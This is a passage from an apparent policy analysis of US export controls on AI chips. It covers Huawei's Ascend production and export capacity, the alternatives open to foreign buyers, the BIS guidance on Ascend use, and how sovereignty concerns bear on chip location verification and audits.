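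US export rules measure chips by total processing performance, and the 950 scores lower than its predecessor, the 910C. The 910C's score is 781 × 16, or about 12,500, while the 950's is 1,000 × 8, or 8,000, about half that of the H100. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire took this as a sign that Huawei was struggling to make advanced chips inside China. Epoch AI suggests more specifically that the score fell because Huawei shrank the dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, as smaller dies are easier to make without defects. Unlike the 910C, the 950 handles 8-bit and 4-bit formats directly, so it is probably the better chip for running recent models.

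Huawei's chips are far behind Nvidia's current products. A B300 does nearly seven times as much 4-bit arithmetic as Huawei's 950, and a Rubin does more than 17 times as much. Huawei has since brought the 960DT forward by three quarters. It is now due in the first quarter of 2027, and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If the 960DT arrives on time and at its planned speed, Rubin's lead will shrink to about nine times.

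Peak figures probably overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. On paper, the 910C has almost 80% of the H100's performance, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that it delivers 60% in practice.

The chips are not clearly cheap either. Epoch AI assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, at which the two would offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar. But *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card in September 2026, up 20% to 50% in two months. At that price, an H100-equivalent costs about $74,000 from Huawei and $12,000 from Nvidia. Beijing could subsidise exports, but the bargaining example was generous to Huawei in treating the rival's unit as the cheaper one.

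### Linking many weak chips

Huawei compensates for less advanced chip manufacturing by linking more chips together. Xu said mainland China would lag in chip manufacturing for a relatively long time, so Huawei would build large systems with chips made using the processes available to it. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard unit links 72 GPUs in one rack. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in late 2026, will link 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips.

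Xu promised that this SuperPoD would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-GPU Rubin system. But it has 114 times as many chips, so each Ascend chip would have about a seventeenth of a Rubin GPU's computing power. About 1,200 Nvidia B300s, which fit in 17 racks, would match the SuperPoD's speed at 4-bit arithmetic. Huawei's system takes up 160 cabinets, 32 of them only for communications, and 1,000 square metres of floor.

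Xu's specifications did not include power consumption. The system almost certainly uses more electricity for the same work, because chips made with an older process need more energy per operation and the extra switches and optical modules also draw power. A buyer with cheap electricity may not mind, but a limited grid connection would mean less computing from the same site.

More parts also mean more failures. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip together with its links fails once every five years on average, and that one failure interrupts a training run that uses the whole system. A run would then stop about every 36 hours on 1,200 B300s and about every five hours on 8,192 Ascends. Huawei says that it has made its optical links 100 times more reliable and that they switch around faults too quickly for the software to detect. This would help with broken links but not with broken chips.

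The speed of a connection can also depend on how far apart two chips are in the system. In Nvidia's rack and in the CloudMatrix 384, every chip can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei cannot do this with the SuperPoD's 8,192 chips, so it connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the SuperPoD. Traffic between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. Each chip can send 1 TB/s into this network, as the table shows, but much less may reach a distant chip.

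The design suits mixture-of-experts models, which include many recent models. In these, each piece of text passes through only a few of the model's many parts. An operator can spread the parts over hundreds of chips, and the messages between them are small. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is most competitive in large systems, but Huawei has not published the network measurements that a buyer would need to check this.

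### The software gap

Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA is CANN, first released in 2018. Most AI developers use neither directly. They write in a framework such as PyTorch, which describes a model as a series of standard operations and calls a kernel, a small program for a particular chip, to carry out each one. Moving a model from Nvidia to Ascend involves several steps:

1. Engineers point the framework at CANN and replace any code that calls CUDA directly.
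2. They look for operations that have no CANN kernel, or only a slow one, and write new kernels for them.
3. They convert number formats that the chip cannot handle. The 910C, for example, has no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers.
4. They divide the model among the chips again, because the groups and links differ from Nvidia's.
5. They check that the results match the original, then tune the system for speed.

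The software that serves a model can matter more than the hardware. Epoch AI cites tests in which one Nvidia rack produced either 1,920 or 9,228 tokens (pieces of text) per second per GPU, depending only on that software.

Huawei has tried to make porting easier. Earlier Ascend chips applied each instruction to a whole block of data, which made them hard to program and incompatible with code for Nvidia GPUs. The 950 adds support for the many-threaded style that CUDA uses. Huawei also promised to release most of CANN as open source by the end of 2025. Its chip division says the software barrier has weakened over the past 18 months, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). DeepSeek has also released tools to help other developers use Ascend.

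Ascend's record is much better for running models than for training them. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that developers trained over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. Huawei does train its own Pangu models on Ascend. But The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that in September 2026 leading Chinese labs still relied largely on Nvidia for training and used more domestic chips to run the finished models. DeepSeek plans to run its models on at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

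The size of the gap therefore depends on the buyer. A ministry that wants to run a DeepSeek model can use work that Chinese engineers have already done. A data centre that rents chips to hundreds of companies would have to persuade each one to port its CUDA code.

### What limits production

For years Huawei depended on Taiwanese factories. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through an intermediary, in violation of US controls. Patel and colleagues expected this stock to run out by mid-2026, leaving Huawei to rely on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. They thought SMIC would have enough capacity, since they calculated that Ascend needed at most 20,000 wafers a month. They conservatively estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to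 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

That capacity now looks tighter. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that SMIC was running at 98% of capacity in November 2026. The same production lines also make smartphone chips and chips for Huawei's Chinese competitors, one of which, Cambricon, was aiming for half a million AI chips in 2026.

The November 2026 rule may add to the queue. Previously, foreign factories could make chips for Chinese designers without a licence by certifying that each chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule ended this exemption for advanced processes. *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 经济观察报, relays unconfirmed market reports that TSMC has suspended the affected orders unless the customer has a US licence. Patel and colleagues had assumed that Chinese phone companies would use TSMC, leaving SMIC's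 lines free for AI chips. The rule made Nvidia chips harder to buy in Malaysia, and it will also make Ascend chips scarcer if those orders move to SMIC.

Many of the dies that SMIC makes do not work. Defects land at random on a wafer, so the share of good dies (the yield) falls exponentially as dies get larger. Epoch AI gives the example of a process that yields 70% for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, the yield would be about 18% for a die the size of the 910C's and 35% for one the size of the 950's. More of the smaller 950 dies also fit on each wafer, so Huawei would get more than three times as many good dies per wafer as with the 910C. Some good dies are then lost in packaging, when the factory joins processor dies and memory into one chip.

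Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's chip production. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung delivered seven million of those stacks in the month after the controls were announced and before they were enforced. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million chips, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to replace the foreign supply. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in November 2026 no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and Huawei had not said who makes the memory in its new chips.

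Smuggled memory makes up some of the shortfall. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by *The Information* that the 960DT will run largely on memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which are not allowed to sell it to China. Smugglers attach the memory to nearly worthless processors, ship the packages to Hong Kong and remove the memory in mainland workshops. Huawei has reportedly asked some customers to find their own memory. The report relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, but the price rise it describes, from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 a unit in a year, fits the rise in Ascend prices. Foreign buyers of the 960DT would be relying on this supply.

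All three problems stem from controls on manufacturing equipment. SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on a chip, so it prints fine features in several passes on older machines. This is slower and causes more defects. Its best process fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the one TSMC uses for Rubin. But the controls have gaps. Patel and colleagues point out that Japan and the Netherlands often follow American restrictions months later or not at all, so Chinese companies can stockpile tools in the meantime. Huawei, which is building its own factories, spent $7.3 billion on equipment in 2024.

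### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei does not publish its output, and the estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four.

| Estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 (all Chinese AI chips) | 200,000 | None |
| Bloomberg's sources, September 2025 | About 300,000 910Cs | 700,000 |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
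| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | About 300,000, without foreign memory |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The figures differ partly because some count dies and others count chips. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, the Bloomberg story carried by Gulf News, reports that Huawei plans up to 1.6 million dies for 2026. That is enough for 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a planned chip with four. Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips would need about three million dies.

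Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is the most detailed, and it converts to H100-equivalents as follows:

1. The total consists of 750,000 950PRs, 320,000 950DTs and 430,000 910Cs.
2. A 950 does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and an H100 does 1,979 trillion, so each 950 counts as 0.505 of an H100. The 1.07 million 950s come to 540,000 H100-equivalents.
3. A 910C does 781 trillion 16-bit operations per second and an H100 does 989 trillion, so each 910C counts as 0.79. The 430,000 910Cs come to 340,000.
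4. The sum is 880,000 H100-equivalents.

By the same method, Nvidia's 2026 output is about 23 million. If all of Huawei's chips fall as far short of their rated speed as DeepSeek found the 910C did, Huawei's useful total is closer to 670,000.

Patel and colleagues had expected Huawei's AI chip output to fall in 2026. They assumed that chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would be of little use, but Huawei designed the 950PR around slower memory that China can make in quantity. The chip is for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's input, which needs less memory bandwidth than generating the answer. 950PRs make up half of Huawei's estimated output in 2026. Forecasts that treat a bottleneck as fixed can therefore be too low. But the other half of the estimate is uncertain, because about two-thirds of those chips use stockpiled or smuggled memory.

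### What could be left for export

In September 2026 Xu said that Huawei did not have enough capacity to meet demand even in China, according to ServerNews, citing *The Register*. Huawei was supplying a limited number of foreign customers but had no plans to expand abroad for now. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, likewise describes a "candid admission that supply cannot keep up." This admission is more credible because a company trying to attract foreign buyers would not normally make it. Huawei is nevertheless exploring sales in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt.

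Chinese orders support what Xu said. DeepSeek's planned order of 160,000 950DTs is half the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Kok and colleagues report waits of more than a year for the latest chips. The November 2026 rule will probably lengthen those waits. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that the computing power Chinese firms could use in overseas data centres would grow from one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If the rule blocked only that growth, Chinese firms would lose 1.8 million H100-equivalents, twice Huawei's output for 2026.

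Huawei is unlikely to have surplus AI chips to export even by 2028. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents that year, and China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the export controls. If Chinese companies wanted chips equal to only a tenth of Nvidia's output, they would need about 10 million H100-equivalents, far more than Huawei is likely to make.

Any sizeable export would therefore take chips from Chinese customers, and Beijing might choose to do that. It has already put other goals ahead of its companies' need for chips by withholding approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Together, those H200s can perform two-thirds as many operations per second as all the chips Huawei makes in a year.

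How many chips China could export depends on how many Huawei makes. In a low case, Huawei has only Chinese HBM after 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this supply alone would be enough for about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and just under one million in 2028. A constant growth rate between those years gives about 350,000 in 2027. In a high case, Huawei makes four million 950s in 2027, as in McGuire's aggressive scenario. By 2028 memory no longer limits production, and Huawei makes the equivalent of five million 910Cs a year, which Patel and colleagues thought possible without that limit. The export shares of 5% and 10% are assumptions, since no public figure exists.

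| H100-equivalents | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low case: output | 880,000 | 350,000 | 1 million |
| Low case: exports at 5% | 44,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 |
| High case: output | 880,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| High case: exports at 10% | 88,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |

Actual exports in 2026 are probably well below the lower figure, given what Xu said. The low case for 2027 may be too low, because Huawei could keep making chips without HBM. CXMT is also growing fast, with revenue in the third quarter of 2026 seven times that of a year earlier, according to Zhang (2026), *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, in the state-run *Global Times*. But much of that growth came from higher prices for ordinary memory, which give CXMT less reason to switch production lines to HBM. The high case requires SMIC, CXMT and the packaging plants all to expand on time, and Beijing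 to allow a tenth of the resulting chips to be exported. The low case seems closer to the truth for 2027, but 2028 is much harder to predict.

These exports would have to supply every buyer outside China. The United States planned to sell 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents, to the United Arab Emirates in 2025. Huawei's annual exports could not match that sale in any year of the low case, but could from 2027 in the high case. By 2028 in the high case, Huawei could fill four orders the size of the one in the bargaining example.

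However, Huawei could fill several small orders a year with little effect on its Chinese customers. For example, a cluster of 3,000 950DTs for a government's own use is about 1,500 H100-equivalents, less than 0.2% of Huawei's output in 2026.

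## What else could a buyer do, and what would leaving US chips cost?

A buyer who dislikes Washington's terms and cannot get enough chips from Huawei could choose another chip designer, rent computing power instead of owning chips, use less computing power, or wait. Most of these options would leave the buyer subject to more American conditions than they first appear to.

### Other designers

US licensing thresholds depend on a chip's performance, so a fast AMD or Google chip needs the same licence as an Nvidia one. Switching to another American supplier may still get the buyer a better price or earlier delivery, and it avoids terms that only one seller imposes. Nvidia now demands that neoclouds run its Fleet Intelligence software, for example, but this does not bind AMD's customers. The Chip Security Act would reduce such differences between suppliers, because its duties would apply to every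 maker's advanced data-centre chips.

Buying a chip designed in Seoul, Bengaluru or Abu Dhabi may not free a buyer from US export law. A competitive design needs an advanced factory, and TSMC and Samsung both use American equipment, so the foreign direct product rule can apply to the chip. A designer could keep the chip below the main licensing threshold, but the buyer would then need at least four of them to match one H100, which was released in 2022.

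Huawei's Chinese competitors aren't subject to the conditions that Washington attaches to US exports, but they are also short of chips, since Cambricon needs the same SMIC production lines as Huawei. Some of their products are available only through Chinese clouds. TechNode's *UCloud brings Hygon's Tianxi AI accelerators to public cloud* (2026) describes one such service. Alibaba rents out large systems built on its own Zhenwu M890 chip, but only to users in China for now, according to TechRadar's *Rent a supernode by the hour*.

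### Renting from an American cloud

A company that rents chips from Amazon or Microsoft does not need an export licence, because the provider owns the chips and deals with the US government. In Southeast Asia, the provider is also exempt from the new licence requirement if it meets the reporting rules. A bank in Jakarta with no Chinese owners might notice only an identity check. If the Commerce Department later required location checks, they would run on the provider's machines.

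Renting therefore shifts the work of meeting most of the conditions to the company that owns the chips. But if that company is American, it can end the service, whereas a buyer who owns a chip with no remote shutdown can keep using it after a dispute. A government that mainly objects to American control would do better to buy chips that report their location than to rent from an American company.

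### Renting from Huawei

TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that customers outside China have been able to rent clusters of Huawei's newest chips since 30 November 2026. The service runs on systems of 1,024 Ascend 950 cards. Huawei says each system runs at up to 1,000 PFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic and twice that in 4-bit, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Each system is therefore equivalent to about 520 H100s.

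Gibson (2026) reports in *Huawei is building an open agentic cloud* that Huawei also promises more than 40 days of stable training and recovery from faults within 10 minutes. If each chip fails once every five years on average, as in the earlier illustration, failures among 1,024 chips would interrupt a training run about 22 times in 40 days. At 10 minutes each, the recoveries would take less than four hours in total. If the system works as Huawei says, frequent failures are a much smaller drawback at this scale.

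The launch reports do not give the chips' location, which is probably China. In August 2025 the hubs of Huawei's Ascend cloud were Gui'an, Ulanqab, Horqin and Wuhu, all in China, according to *Huawei Cloud reports 250% growth in AI computing power* (Gizmochina, 2025). In June 2026 Huawei was still only studying whether to put its newest Ascend chips in its Latin American cloud, and a Huawei executive would not give a timeline, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026).

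Huawei and several other Chinese companies built a separate cluster of 950DTs in the southern port of Shantou, intended for foreign customers from the start. It cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million) and sits next to a landing station for China Telecom's undersea cables. Foreign users send their data to Shantou, where the chips process it, and the results go back by cable, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

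Renting out remote access to its chips lets Huawei earn money abroad and reassign the capacity if Chinese customers need it later. The foreign customer receives no shipment that US officials could trace and has no Ascend servers to maintain. But renting does not add supply, since two customers cannot use the same chip at full speed at once. It also may not avoid US law, because the prohibition that BIS relies on covers using a chip as well as buying one. BIS's guidance does not mention remote use.

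The main drawback of renting a cluster in China is that the customer's data leaves the country and the Chinese authorities could access it. Malaysia is considering Ascend chips for a national AI project meant to keep sensitive government information in the country, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. Renting in China would defeat that purpose. The risk would matter much less to a start-up that trains a model on public data.

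Chinese clouds could solve this problem by building abroad. Alibaba Cloud plans to expand its data centres in Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (Ma, 2026) quotes an analyst who gives tighter data-sovereignty rules as one reason for such expansion. However, because Alibaba is headquartered in China, it needs a US licence to install advanced Nvidia chips there. Without one, it would have to use Chinese chips, which are scarce even in China.

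IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026) reports strong demand for the Huawei service in Southeast Asia and the Emirates. Xu attributes this demand to customers wanting more than one supplier. Xu has a commercial interest in the service, which was three days old when the report appeared.

### Chinese models, and waiting

A buyer can also keep American chips and use a Chinese model. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can download one and run it on any suitable hardware. The conditions on the chips would still apply, but the buyer would not risk losing access to an American model, as Anthropic's foreign customers briefly did in 2026. The buyer also would not have to train its own model, so it may need thousands of chips instead of tens of thousands.

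The choice of model also affects later bargaining. DeepSeek's models already run on Ascend chips, so a ministry that builds its services around one of these models can later switch from Nvidia to Ascend chips with less work. This gives the ministry a better alternative to US chips even while it uses only Nvidia's.

Waiting can make sense because American rules change often. In the earlier invented example, the buyer gains $1 billion with conditions and $2 billion without them. If a year's delay reduces either gain by a tenth, the buyer does better on average by waiting when the chance that Washington drops the conditions is above one in nine. If the delay reduces either gain by a quarter, that chance must be above one in three. An operator with a finished building and impatient customers could easily lose more than a quarter.

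### The May 2025 warning about Ascend chips

Installing Huawei's Ascend chips carries a legal risk. On 13 May 2025, BIS said that using them anywhere in the world violated US export controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips*. BIS then softened the wording to "risks violating U.S. export controls" in its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). The US government later described the guidance as an alert to industry about risks, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Looks to Sell Ascend 910B in UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2025).

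The softer wording still rests on a far-reaching legal argument:

1. Huawei probably designed the chips with American software, or its manufacturer made them on equipment derived from American technology. The foreign direct product rule therefore probably puts them under US export law.
2. Huawei would then have needed a US licence to send its designs to the factory, and the factory would have needed one to send the finished chips back. The involvement of certain companies on the Entity List would also have required a licence.
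3. BIS thinks it likely that somebody went without a required licence, so making the chips probably broke US law.
4. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, finance, transport or service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. Being aware of a high probability counts as knowing.

Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, explains that BIS made it hard for any company to plead ignorance by telling the whole industry that a violation was likely. Lichtenbaum, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, compares this with BIS's lists of aircraft that had flown into Russia in apparent violation of US controls. Anyone who serviced a listed aircraft risked punishment. But the comparison shows a weakness in the Ascend policy. Airlines rely on many foreign companies for parts and repairs, while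 an Ascend owner can get most of its support from Huawei, which is already under US sanctions.

The guidance lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples, but it covers every Chinese-designed chip above the US control threshold. That appears to include the Ascend 950 and any comparable chip from Cambricon or Alibaba. The penalties include fines, prison and loss of export privileges. BIS makes an exception for someone who obtains a chip solely to test what it can do.

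BIS officials have privately told industry groups that the prohibition also covers supplying a part for someone else's Ascend server or updating software that supports the chip. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear, since the supplier of a part is arguably not using or servicing the chip itself. But an American software company may well refuse the work anyway to avoid a dispute with BIS over one customer's Ascend cluster.

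Lichtenbaum also notes that a related rule forbids negotiations to facilitate prohibited dealings. So a buyer that invites a Huawei bid only to get better terms from Nvidia may be taking a legal risk before it orders anything.

There is no publicly known case of BIS punishing a foreign company or government for using Ascend chips. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that no government had tested the guidance by openly defying it by September 2026. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that when Huawei bid in August to supply 2,008 Ascend chips for the Egyptian government's data centres, the State Department began to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Washington's public response was to compete, although it may have made threats in private. BIS would find it hard to fine a foreign government's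 ministry. It could much more easily refuse that country's next Nvidia licence, because it would not have to prove anything in court.

### Licences, software and Beijing

The November 2026 rule strengthened this threat in Southeast Asia, because Washington can now slow or refuse shipments to locally owned data centres. Washington already had that power in the Gulf. TrendForce reports that by mid-2025 the Emirates and Saudi Arabia had agreements for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips.

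American penalties could cost a country far more than its Ascend project is worth. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), while the national AI project has a budget of $494 million. If choosing Huawei cost Malaysia even 1% of a similar sum in future investment, the loss would be about twice the project's budget. Nobody knows whether investors would react that way, and the data centres already built would stay, but a finance minister has reason to consider the risk even if the ministry buying the chips does not.

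The cost of moving software depends more on the number of programs than on the number of chips. If moving a program takes 50 engineers one year, at $100,000 each, the $5 million bill would add about 7% to the cost of 2,000 Ascend chips at the price Huawei was quoting in September, but little more than 0.1% to the cost of 100,000. A small buyer can avoid most of this expense by running a model that already works on Ascend. A company that rents out computing power could be left with idle chips if its tenants refuse to move their programs.

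A buyer that leaves Nvidia also becomes dependent on Huawei for repairs, software updates and the next generation of chips. Beijing can influence all three. It has an export control system, and on 1 December 2026 TechNode reported Chinese controls on certain robots and related technology. Beijing could also limit chip exports without a formal ban by encouraging Huawei to serve Chinese customers first while they are waiting more than a year for chips. A foreign tenant of a cluster in China is even more exposed, because Huawei could cut off its access immediately.

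Owning both US and Chinese chips would protect the buyer better than relying on either alone. But the US government may punish the buyer for adding Chinese chips.

### Which buyers have a real alternative

Among buyers, a government building a national data centre has the best alternative to US chips. It may need only a few thousand chips, mostly to run existing models on government data. *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race* (Adeli, 2026) reports that Huawei's bid in Egypt was for 1,408 Ascend 950s for training and 600 other Ascend chips for running models, with everything built in twelve months. Huawei could supply several orders of that size a year, and the government would keep its data in the country. Such a government could credibly refuse a location check if it is willing to risk American retaliation against the rest of its economy.

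A telecom operator is in a weaker position. It could run a small Ascend cluster for ministries, and the project for which Malaysia is considering Huawei is managed by a state-linked operator, Telekom Malaysia. But many of an operator's business customers will want to run CUDA programs, so it would probably need Nvidia chips as well. BIS can also put a company on the Entity List far more easily than it can punish a government. Without firm state backing, an operator would probably do better to resell an American cloud service or accept conditions on its own chips.

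A buyer building a frontier-scale campus has almost no alternative to accepting the export conditions on US chips. To match the 120,000 H100-equivalents that the United States planned to sell to the Emirates in 2025, the buyer would have to rent about 230 of Huawei's 1,024-card systems. Other US chips come with the same conditions, and no other Chinese maker has that much capacity to spare. The only practical alternative is to wait, at the risk of having land, power and customers ready but no chips.

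## Which conditions do buyers see as a threat to sovereignty, and can they be made acceptable?

Governments care about what a condition lets another government see or do, so even a buyer with no real alternative to Nvidia may refuse some conditions outright, while a ministry with a good offer from Huawei may readily accept others. No cabinet would treat filing reports with Washington the same as a remote shutdown switch, even though the two could cost a data centre the same amount.

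This table runs from the least intrusive condition to the most intrusive.

| Condition | What the US government learns or controls | What the importer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Sales reporting | Who bought how many chips, and who owns them now | Some commercial secrecy |
| Physical security | Whether the site meets agreed standards for locks, guards and staff | Money, and some choice of staff |
| On-site audits | Serial numbers, the layout of the site and whatever else the inspector notices | The right to decide who comes in |
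| Location verification | Roughly where each chip is, and when it is online | The ability to move chips unobserved |
| Limits on customers | Who may use the chips | Income, and part of its own trade policy |
| Reports on workloads | What jobs the chips run, and for whom | Commercial and state secrets |
| Remote disabling | Whether the chips work at all | Control of the data centre |

Few buyers have much to fear from sales reports. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, suggested that BIS could require notice of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip. This would barely affect a customer that keeps its chips. Guards, locks and staff vetting cost more, but an operator with $3 billion of chips in a building wants most of them anyway.

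Location verification is harder to rank by intrusiveness. It reveals less than an audit, since an inspector in the building may also see the cooling system, the empty racks and the names of tenants. It ranks as more intrusive here because the software stays in the machine after an inspector would have left, and it reports to someone outside the country. A government might well prefer the software if it has secrets on site, or the inspector if it distrusts American code.

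Reports, guards, audits and location checks all leave the operator free to choose its business, but limits on customers do not. Reports on workloads also affect customers that the US government has no dispute with. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group that criticises the Chip Security Act, describes a 2024 CNAS proposal under which users would report data on their processing to the chips' manufacturers. A health ministry or a central bank would find such reporting hard to accept from any foreign supplier.

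### What a timed reply reveals

The earlier location example used the speed of light in empty space, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, but most signals travel through glass fibre, where light covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres.

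That circle takes in peninsular Malaysia, Singapore and much of Sumatra. It leaves out Bangkok and Jakarta, each nearly 1,200 kilometres away, and all of China. A smuggler could get around the fibre limit with a microwave radio link, which carries signals at almost the speed of light, so a cautious verifier would still use a radius of 1,500 kilometres. The chip is probably much closer than either radius, because cables don't run straight and switches add delay.

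Using more landmarks narrows the area where the chip could be. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The Chip Security Act* (2025), puts the median accuracy at about 60 miles with a dozen or so servers and calls this good enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". That is true of large countries, but Johor is just across a narrow strait from Singapore, and a 60-mile error is too large to tell them apart. However, Washington mostly needs to know that the chip is not in China, and the method is accurate enough to show that for a chip in Johor.

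An operator can make the location test useless by delaying the replies. If the round trip takes 100 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 10,000 kilometres by fibre, an area that includes China. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that such a wide range is suspicious. An honest operator with a bad connection would look suspicious too, so a fair system would need a way to repeat the test before anyone alleges smuggling.

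Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that the location check would reveal nothing about what a customer does with a chip, or even exactly where the chip is. That is true of a single ping, but each chip responds with its own key, so frequent pings show how many chips a site is running and when they go offline. If 20,000 chips stop responding for a week, the verifier can infer a power failure or a rebuild that the owner might want to keep private. Testing a random sample once a month would reveal far less.

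Knowing a chip's location also doesn't identify its user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Identifying the user has mattered more since the November 2026 rule, which is partly about Chinese companies renting chips that never move. A buyer that accepts location pings hoping to avoid questions about its tenants will probably still be asked about them.

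### Inspectors or pings?

The October 2026 CSET report *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares ways to check where a chip is. It covers physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS and pings. Each method was judged on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable (Feldgoise, interviewed in Tavenner 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria.

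The rejected methods include pointing a camera at the server racks, which a government might have preferred. All of them fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of inspections and pings. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. CSET concludes that the best system would probably use pings, backed by a small number of inspections. Feldgoise says that pings have serious limitations and that it is impossible to know how much smuggling this system would deter. The potential gain is large, though, since by one estimate over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

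None of the four criteria covers whether a host government would agree to the check. CSET's results show which method Washington should want, but a buyer could reasonably prefer the more expensive one.

A buyer who prefers audits will want to know the date in advance, but Rehman wants both scheduled and surprise visits so that operators cannot remove evidence first. Surprise probably matters less for missing chips than for other offences. An operator that has sent 5,000 chips to China cannot hide the empty slots by removing equipment. It would have to bring the chips back or borrow others, and the inspector could detect borrowed chips by having a random sample sign a number with their own keys. A scheduled audit can therefore catch diversion, though it would be much worse at catching a forbidden tenant.

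Many military and intelligence data centres are air-gapped, meaning that they have no connection to outside networks, so landmark servers cannot ping their chips to check where they are. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says such sites can use audits or have an American operator certify the chips. A foreign defence ministry that runs its own site has no American operator. Unless Commerce accepts a certificate from somebody else, the ministry would have to let inspectors in, though it has more to keep secret than other buyers.

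### The fear of a kill switch

China has objected to chip tracking more openly than any other importing government. On 31 July 2025 its cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. The regulator cited the call in Congress for tracking, as well as unnamed American AI experts who said that Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips (Tang 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

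The Chinese statement is poor evidence about buyers elsewhere, because the tracking is meant to keep chips out of China and the Chinese government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Other governments may still take the objection seriously, because an official in Abu Dhabi or Jakarta cannot easily check Nvidia's denial.

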